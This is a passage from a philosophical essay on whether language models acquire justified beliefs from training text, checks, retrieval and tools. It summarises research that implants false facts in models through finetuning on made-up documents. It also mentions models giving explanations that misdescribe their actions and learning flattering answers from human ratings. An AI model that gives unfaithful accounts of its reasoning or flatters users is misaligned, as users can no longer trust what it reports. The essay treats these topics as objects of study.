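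Other people may also have asked the questions that the model can't. If someone on a local history forum asks the historian for his source and he names the council minutes, the model is trained on both the question and the answer. The model still has to learn something from the exchange, as does a person who reads the thread years later without posting.

### Text written for models

Some people now write with language models in mind. The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he writes partly for AIs, and some websites provide a file called llms.txt, which summarises their contents for models. These files are mainly meant for models to read in the prompt while answering a user. People less often address a text to a particular model and then train that model on it.

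Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its family of language models, describes the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and says it wrote the document mainly for Claude, though most of the sentences are about Claude rather than directly to it. Much of the document consists of hopes, requests and explanations, which aren't testimony. But Anthropic also makes factual claims in it about Claude's situation, and commitments such as preserving the weights (the parameters) of models it has released. The document therefore has an intended addressee and an identifiable speaker that takes responsibility for the content.

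Anthropic trains Claude to predict and understand the constitution, and uses the constitution to produce and grade other training data. Some of this later training has the same form as pretraining because the model learns to predict whole documents, including made-up ones about Claude.

On Hinchman's account, a speaker tells someone something only if that person recognises what the speaker is trying to do, so Anthropic's intention to address Claude isn't enough. The formula for a gradient update is the same whether a document is addressed to Claude or to the historian's sister. A model that has already learned a lot may represent who is addressing whom in order to predict the next word, but that is different from taking itself to be the one addressed, or trusting the writer because of it.

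In the false-fact experiment by Slocum and colleagues, the model recognised the warning notices when it saw them in a prompt but mostly learned the false claims anyway. So even if a model interprets a document correctly in a prompt, we can't infer that it interpreted the document the same way during training.

After training, a model might recognise that a text it learned from was written for it. Suppose a mother records a message for her son saying that the bridge at Velm opened in 1931, and somebody plays it while he is asleep. He wakes up believing the date without knowing why. On the assurance view, his mother hasn't yet told him anything, even though she addressed the message to him and he got the belief from it. If he later hears the recording while awake, he can accept her word, and his belief can rest on it from then on. But that wouldn't show that his belief was justified when he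 woke up.

Training a model on its developer's assurances may produce the model's trust as well as its belief, which is a further problem. Hinchman says that a speaker doesn't normally force people to trust her, and he sets aside cases in which she brainwashes them into it. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem when it says that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the endorsement isn't strong evidence that the constitution is right.

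### What depends on having an addressee

Language models have also made philosophers reconsider who can give testimony. Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that the usual theories reserve it for people. They assume that a testifier must have intentions, be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and be something we can trust rather than merely rely on. Yet when a car's navigation system announces that a road is closed, the driver believes it, and she learns it from a sentence rather than an instrument reading. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that passengers can properly believe them.

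Freiman's three assumptions are all about the speaker, and the historian satisfies them. He intended to inform people, we can criticise him for carelessness, and we can trust him. Pretraining challenges the ordinary concept of testimony because the recipient isn't a person, even though the testifier is. When another model wrote the text, the testifier may not fit the concept either.

The broader definitions of testimony don't require the recipient to be the person addressed. On Lackey's definition, which Freiman quotes, someone testifies if he reasonably intends his words to convey a piece of information, or if others reasonably take them to convey it. The historian meets the first condition even if nobody reads his book. If a model can't get testimonial justification from the book, the reason must lie in the requirements for justification rather than the definition of testimony.

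You and Evelyn differ only in whether you were addressed, so comparing the two of you shows what address contributes. On the person-to-person version of the assurance view, she lacks the kind of justification that you have. A model in pretraining lacks it too, either because the writer was addressing someone else or because the model didn't recognise and accept the writer's invitation. The view therefore draws a decisive line between you and the model, but it puts the astronomer's colleague, the woman who bought the letter and Evelyn on the model's side. Someone who thinks these three people learned from testimony in the ordinary way should reject the view, while anyone who accepts it should allow that a belief can be well founded without an assurance.

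None of the other theories gives the addressee a special status. Reductionists ask whether Evelyn has good reasons to trust your friend, and she can have those even from behind a door. Burge's Acceptance Principle applies to anything presented as true that the hearer understands, regardless of whom it is addressed to, and Hinchman criticises it for this. A model may still fail these theories' other conditions, such as having good reasons for trust or understanding a sentence as somebody's assertion. For a reliabilist, being addressed matters only if people who weren't addressed are more likely to be misled. They often are by private jokes and by notes containing the word "tomorrow", but hardly ever by a plain statement of the year a bridge opened.

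## Whether checks after training can supply what was missing

A person who picks up a belief uncritically can find good reasons for it later. Suppose that on the afternoon when a drug had removed her readiness to doubt, the woman read that the bridge at Velm opened in 1931. A month later, she finds the date in the council minutes at the town archive. If she now believes it because of the minutes, her belief is justified from that day on, even if it wasn't when she formed it. After pretraining, developers train a model further, and it may then reason, search the web and run code. Perhaps these later checks can justify its belief-like states in the same way.

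### Having a reason and believing for it

Finding a good reason for a belief isn't enough to justify it. Suppose the woman remembers exactly what the minutes say, but still believes the date only because 1931 is her lucky number. She has an excellent reason for her belief, but she doesn't hold the belief for that reason. Philosophers call the missing connection between reason and belief the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think a belief is justified only if it is based on a reason.

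A person can hold a belief for a reason that didn't produce it. On Ru Ye's account, a reason can start to sustain an existing belief, provided that it does so because the person believes that it supports the belief. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone infers that Pablo Neruda was a great poet from the premises that Neruda was a revolutionary and that all great poets are revolutionaries. The person later sees that this doesn't follow, but by then believes that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that all its winners are great poets, and so keeps the same belief for different reasons.

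A reason can also help to cause a belief without being its basis. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, is so flustered that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees her helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts.

Keith Lehrer argued that a reason may give someone knowledge without causing the belief. He imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes, because of a card reading, that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves it. The argument alone would never convince him, because he badly wants to believe that one man committed all eight. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer's belief results solely from the card reading.

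If Lehrer is right, a model that recognises a sound argument for 1931 might have a justified state even if the argument makes no difference to its answer. If Goldman is right, we need to find out whether it does. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes an account that suggests a test. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise the belief on losing that reason. Kevin McCain proposes that, again roughly, changing the reason must change the belief, once we set aside any other causes that would have been enough by themselves.

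Suppose a model answers "1931" from what it learned in pretraining. It then searches the archive's website, finds the minutes and answers "1931, according to the council minutes". The minutes may have supplied only the citation. Removing them wouldn't show whether the answer depended on them, because a belief with two good supports can survive the loss of either. A better test is to change the year in the retrieved minutes to 1934 and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still answers "1931", its answer doesn't rest on the minutes.

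If the model outputs "1934", its output in that conversation depends on the minutes, but they don't change what pretraining left in its parameters. The woman keeps her new reason afterward, whereas a model with no memory of the search starts the next conversation with only what it learned in training.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models' outputs systematically lack proper basing. He had models speed up computer programs, a task where the causes of success were hard to observe. About 72% of their actions succeeded, but only 41% of their explanations matched what really happened. In one case, the model recommended processing several numbers at once and predicted that this would reduce delays in fetching data from memory. The program ran faster, but for another reason. He also had models choose settings for training other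 models, where the causes of success were easier to observe. There, 90% of the explanations were right, but only 60% of the actions worked.

These results show that a model can act well and explain badly, or the reverse, but they don't show that its actions aren't based on its explanations. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a wrong diagnosis and happens to cure the patient has still based the prescription on the diagnosis. So has a doctor who makes the right diagnosis and prescribes a drug for it that fails. To show that the prescription wasn't based on the diagnosis, one would have to change the diagnosis and find that the prescription stayed the same. Chacón Sartori accepts that two domains can't establish a general pattern.

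*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models don't use good reasons they have. It compares how often models object to a false claim when a user asks them to verify it and when the user assumes it while asking for something else. They object less in the second case, though the gap was smaller for the Qwen 3.5 models than for the others. They also object less when the user attributes the claim to a textbook than to a friend. Such a model could correctly tell you that the bridge didn't open in 1913 if you asked, but still help you plan its centenary for 2013. So a model's ability to check a claim doesn't show that its answers depend on such checks.

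### Repeating an answer and weighing evidence

Owain Evans wrote the Alignment Forum post *How do LLMs give truthful answers* when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, so its description of what models can do is now out of date. In one example, GPT-3.5, an even older model, immediately answered "No" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Evans was confident that it hadn't evaluated the proof. He pointed out that if a model is asked for its grounds after such an answer, the reasoning it produces can't be what caused the answer.

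Evans suggested that such a model does something like aggregating many people's answers, rather than simply parroting one person. It gives more weight to relevant answers and to the kinds of sources that led to truthful answers in later training. This can be more accurate than most individuals, as an average of many forecasts often is, but it fails when nearly all the sources share a mistake. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering is much more likely to cause the answer, though he noted that models don't always follow it. He described these ideas as quick takes, some of them speculative.

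Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning before they respond. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites evidence that these models are better at judging whether users' claims are true, but notes earlier studies left it unclear whether reasoning helps when a question assumes something false.

Reasoning can expose conflicts between things a model has already learned. Suppose it learned in pretraining both the misprint, 1913, and the fact that the bridge's chief engineer was born in 1899. If it works out that he would have been 14 and drops the misprint, it has made a real check. Its new answer also passes the test for basing if it would have kept 1913 had the engineer been born in 1869. But the reasons came from the same training as the mistake. If everything the model had learned about Velm came from one guidebook, there might be no conflict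 to find. Asking the model the same question twenty times and taking the most common answer has the same limit, because this can reveal unstable answers but can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently.

Recent experiments suggest that models are bad at catching falsehoods they learned in training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents that assumed one false fact. They then translated the copies' internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". Such terms appeared when a copy processed other false facts, but not when it processed the one it had been trained on. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to use answers written by a different model for the other facts. But the result fits with Slocum and colleagues'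 finding that their finetuned models mostly kept implanted falsehoods when asked to scrutinise them.

Slocum and colleagues also found that training can weaken the check itself. The original Llama model rated many of the invented documents as very likely machine-written, but after training on them, it rated documents about its own implanted fact as more realistic than it had before. A person fooled by a forger may likewise judge the next forgery by how well it matches the earlier ones.

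Evans mentioned that a model could also be trained to give immediately the answers it had previously reached by careful reasoning. Whether those answers would still rest on that reasoning depends on a dispute about human memory. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they seem justified in believing it. Some philosophers say that a belief can be based on the reason that originally produced it, even after the believer has forgotten that reason. On their view, the model's quick answer could rest on its earlier reasoning, but it couldn't on views that require a person to possess the reason now.

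### Past corrections and present ones

Reynolds offers a way to work out what each later check can do. He uses "arrangement" to mean a model together with any records, tools, checkers or human reviewers that can affect its output on a particular task. On his account, an output is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the output and the facts can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

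An output has derivative answerability if it benefits from corrections that people made before or during training, such as the one that followed the reader's letter about the 1930 date. The correction must survive in the trained model, and people must have made it because of the facts. Propagandists also revise their texts constantly, but they do so to follow the party line or to be more persuasive, so a model trained on their work inherits revisions made for those reasons.

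Live answerability requires that a newly discovered discrepancy can still affect the output. If an archivist discovers tomorrow that the minutes are forged, a model whose training is over can't take that into account unless it receives the new information, for example by searching the archive's website before answering.

A live route doesn't guarantee that errors get corrected. For what Reynolds calls corrective control, an arrangement needs five features:

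1. **Target access.** Information that varies with the facts reaches the arrangement. The model can open the scanned minutes, for example.
2. **Detectability.** The arrangement can register a mismatch by consulting some standard, as when the model compares its own date with the one in the minutes.
3. **Independence.** The check doesn't merely repeat the original mistake, as a web page copied from the faulty guidebook would.
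4. **Attribution.** The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response. "The year is wrong" is more useful than "something on this page is wrong".
5. **Effective uptake.** Finding the mismatch can change the answer for the better, and in time.

All five features have to be present along one connected path. In Reynolds's example, a second instrument correctly warns that a thermometer is drifting, but everyone ignores the warnings, so the arrangement has the first four features but lacks uptake. Above a bare minimum, each feature comes in degrees. Together they describe what an arrangement could correct, which may be very different from how often it corrects anything.

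Reynolds predicts from this account that training should preserve general patterns in people's writing better than it preserves particulars such as quotations, catalogue numbers and lists of authors. Retrieval should help most with those particulars. It should improve a medical system's answers to questions about guidelines much more than its answers to questions that require measuring something in the patient. Reynolds describes how researchers could test such predictions, but his paper reports no results from real systems.

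Reynolds denies that a text-trained model is a normal hearer, as part of a broader claim that such a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The model is outside the present exchange between people, so it neither trusts speakers under shared norms nor takes responsibility as a speaker.

### A reader with only an old library

Suppose a man grows up in an ordinary town and then lives alone on an island, with a library whose newest book dates from 1950. He reads there that the bridge at Velm opened in 1931. When a flood destroys the bridge in 1962, he still believes it is standing, and he has no way to find out otherwise on the island. But this doesn't make his belief that it opened in 1931 any worse. If the year is a misprint, he may still find the mistake by checking another book.

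Suppose the library burns down, and he has only his memory of it. He can no longer learn of new discrepancies or look up old ones, yet it would be strange to say that he lost his justification for believing that the bridge opened in 1931 in the fire. So testimonial justification for a belief about the settled past doesn't require live answerability. Reynolds's account is consistent with this, since he separates corrective control from reliability and doesn't offer it as a theory of justification. A lack of live routes matters most for claims about things that change, such as whether the bridge is open today.

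The man's case also makes it harder to rely heavily on the point that a model is outside the exchange. He can't question the historian, complain to him or even find out whether the historian is alive. A defender of Reynolds could answer that the man learned the practice of telling and trusting as a child, and kept his standing in it on the island.

Reynolds discusses a person without that childhood, Izzy, whom Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) imagine living since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen of text. They argue that Izzy's words can still refer to things, and Reynolds replies that Izzy has no way to see, measure or try anything. If people answer Izzy's questions on the screen, he takes part in testimony, although he has never seen a bridge. If the screen shows only old books, he is much closer to a pretrained model. On Burge's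 view, he is entitled to believe what the books present as true, provided he understands it as somebody's assertion. For a reductionist, the problem is that he has never been able to compare what people write with anything he has seen for himself.

### What retrieval, code and verifiers can check

Retrieval gives a model access to records, but it can fail without any visible sign. For instance, the search index may be out of date, the software may return only half of a record, or a passage may match the question's wording but be about something else. If a search for the Velm bridge returns three pages copied from one guidebook, the pages aren't independent checks.

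Good records help only if the model uses them properly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models were confident and accurate when given correct evidence for an answer, but responded inconsistently when the evidence conflicted. A model will face conflicting evidence whenever retrieval has something to correct. Irrelevant evidence also lowered the models' confidence and accuracy, although it should have made no difference.

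Good retrieval gives the model more testimony, since the minutes are the clerk's report of what happened. The woman also gets more testimony when she visits the archive, and that doesn't make her new reason worse. But retrieval may give the model a well-founded answer in one conversation without changing its old state.

Running code, by contrast, lets a model check a claim independently of whoever made it. If a manual says that a program ignores blank lines, a model can write a short test, run it and discover that the program crashes on them. The error message reaches the model as text, but it is no more testimony than the reading on a digital thermometer, because the program's behaviour determines the result. Code can check only what a computer can do or calculate, so it can confirm that someone born in 1899 turned 14 in 1913 but can't find out when a bridge opened.

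In reinforcement learning against a verifier, developers reward the model for answers that pass an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. Reynolds thinks all five features can be present during this training, for whatever the verifier covers. Once the training stops, the model keeps the benefit of past corrections but can't detect new errors in the same way, like a student who practised with an answer key and then sits the exam without it. A reliabilist should welcome this training, because it makes the model more likely to be right.

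A program can't verify that the bridge opened in 1931 without an answer key that somebody compiled from books and records. Training on human ratings is an even less direct check. If raters reward confident or flattering answers, the model learns to give them, and the ratings improve accuracy only to the extent that raters look things up.

Checking some facts might still help justify others. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that someone who can't remember where he learned what he believes about tigers might defend his belief by saying that he feels sure and that such feelings have been reliable in the past. A model tested on thousands of dates might similarly learn when its recall is reliable. Its answer about Velm could then rest partly on its record in those tests, even though nobody had checked that date. This would be the most useful thing later training could do for the claim, because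 it could extend to other unchecked facts. None of these studies tests whether a model's answers rest on its record in this way.

### Comparing testimony with testimony

A model trained only on text may have processed a million reports about when shops close, but unlike the woman, it has never checked one by trying a shop's door. It therefore seems to lack the support that reductionists ask for, which is evidence other than testimony.

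C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that people haven't checked enough testimony for themselves either. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, quotes his remark that "many of us have never seen a baby born". Coady adds that few of us have examined the circulation of the blood, the geography of the world or a fair sample of the laws we live under. His argument combines two familiar objections to global reductionism into a dilemma: the evidence for trusting testimony is circular if it includes what others have told us, and too scarce if it doesn't.

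Coady directed this argument at Hume, although O'Brien (2020) denies in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* that Hume held the view Coady was criticizing. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is an irreducible source of knowledge, like perception and memory. If he is right, a model's lack of other evidence isn't by itself an objection to the claim about Velm.

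Shogenji defends the reductionist by arguing that we have far more evidence than Coady allows, because we can confirm testimony without checking the very thing that someone told us. Suppose you hear that it is snowing in Maine, and then see a train from Maine with snow on its roof. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, $T$ the report and $N$ what you see. By the rules of probability,

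$$P(C \mid N, T) > P(C \mid T) \quad \text{if} \quad P(N \mid C, T) > P(N \mid T)$$

If the credibility of testimony makes snow on a train's roof more likely, then seeing the snow makes it more likely that testimony is credible. But you may know only from other people that the train comes from Maine. Shogenji replies that you needn't presume they are right. You can treat the credibility of testimony, including theirs, as the hypothesis under test and see whether its predictions come true.

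A single observation of this kind might be weak evidence, but we make them all day. If each one multiplied the odds that testimony is credible by only 1.1, fifty independent observations would multiply those odds by about 117.

Shogenji thinks that even a small child has such evidence. To learn that the French word "amer" means bitter, the child has to notice that people use it when they taste things she finds bitter too. These experiences teach her what the word means and show her that people tend to use it truthfully. She couldn't understand anyone without them, so they help cause her to believe what people tell her. Shogenji takes this to answer the worry that her trust isn't based on her evidence. This answer may not be enough, because a belief can have causes that it isn't based on, as when seeing Sylvia helped cause the man's belief about his leg.

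A text-only model can't use this defence, because Shogenji allows the hearer only her own perception and memory, excluding memories of what others told her. The model learned "bitter" from the word's relations to other words and has never tasted anything. It can check a report of snow in Maine against other reports, such as those of late trains, but it can't see snow on a roof.

If the people who wrote the training texts worked independently, their agreement is some reason to think most of them were telling the truth, since that would make the agreement easier to explain. But a long series of novels can be just as consistent, and the model has mostly other texts to go on in working out which writers were independent.

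Besides mathematical claims, a text-only model can check claims about other texts. If a critic claims that a novel opens with a funeral, and the novel is also in the training collection, the model can compare the claim with the novel. Such comparisons give the model some evidence about whether writers can be trusted, but mainly on mathematics and on what other texts contain.

### What images and tools add

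Images extend this evidence to things that people can see. A model trained on pictures with captions can learn that people tend to write "red bus" next to pictures of red buses, which is similar to what the child learns about "amer". Reynolds cautions that such a model learns about the visible world only through images that someone has selected, framed and captioned. A user can also show a model a photograph of the parapet at Velm with "1934" carved into it, giving it the same defeater that the woman found. The model may know only from the caption that this is the bridge at Velm, just as the woman may know it only from a road sign.

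Tools give a model additional checks that it can repeat many times. A model that can run code might compare thousands of statements in software manuals with what the software does, which is more firsthand checking than most people have done on any subject. But the sample is narrow, so finding that the manuals are accurate gives some reason to trust people who write manuals and much less reason to trust, for example, local historians.

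The results of a check also have to last. When the woman finds a shop shut, as a notice said it would be, the experience can affect how much she trusts notices for years. The result a model gets from a tool affects the current conversation, but is then lost unless the system stores it or developers train the model on it.

Coady's argument limits how much evidence a reductionist can demand of such a model. Nobody is justified in trusting testimony if that requires having checked a fair sample of everything people say. If it requires only the patchy evidence that an ordinary person or a small child has, a model that learned from images and the results of its own tests might have enough, at least on some subjects. A model trained on text alone has little of the evidence that either standard requires.
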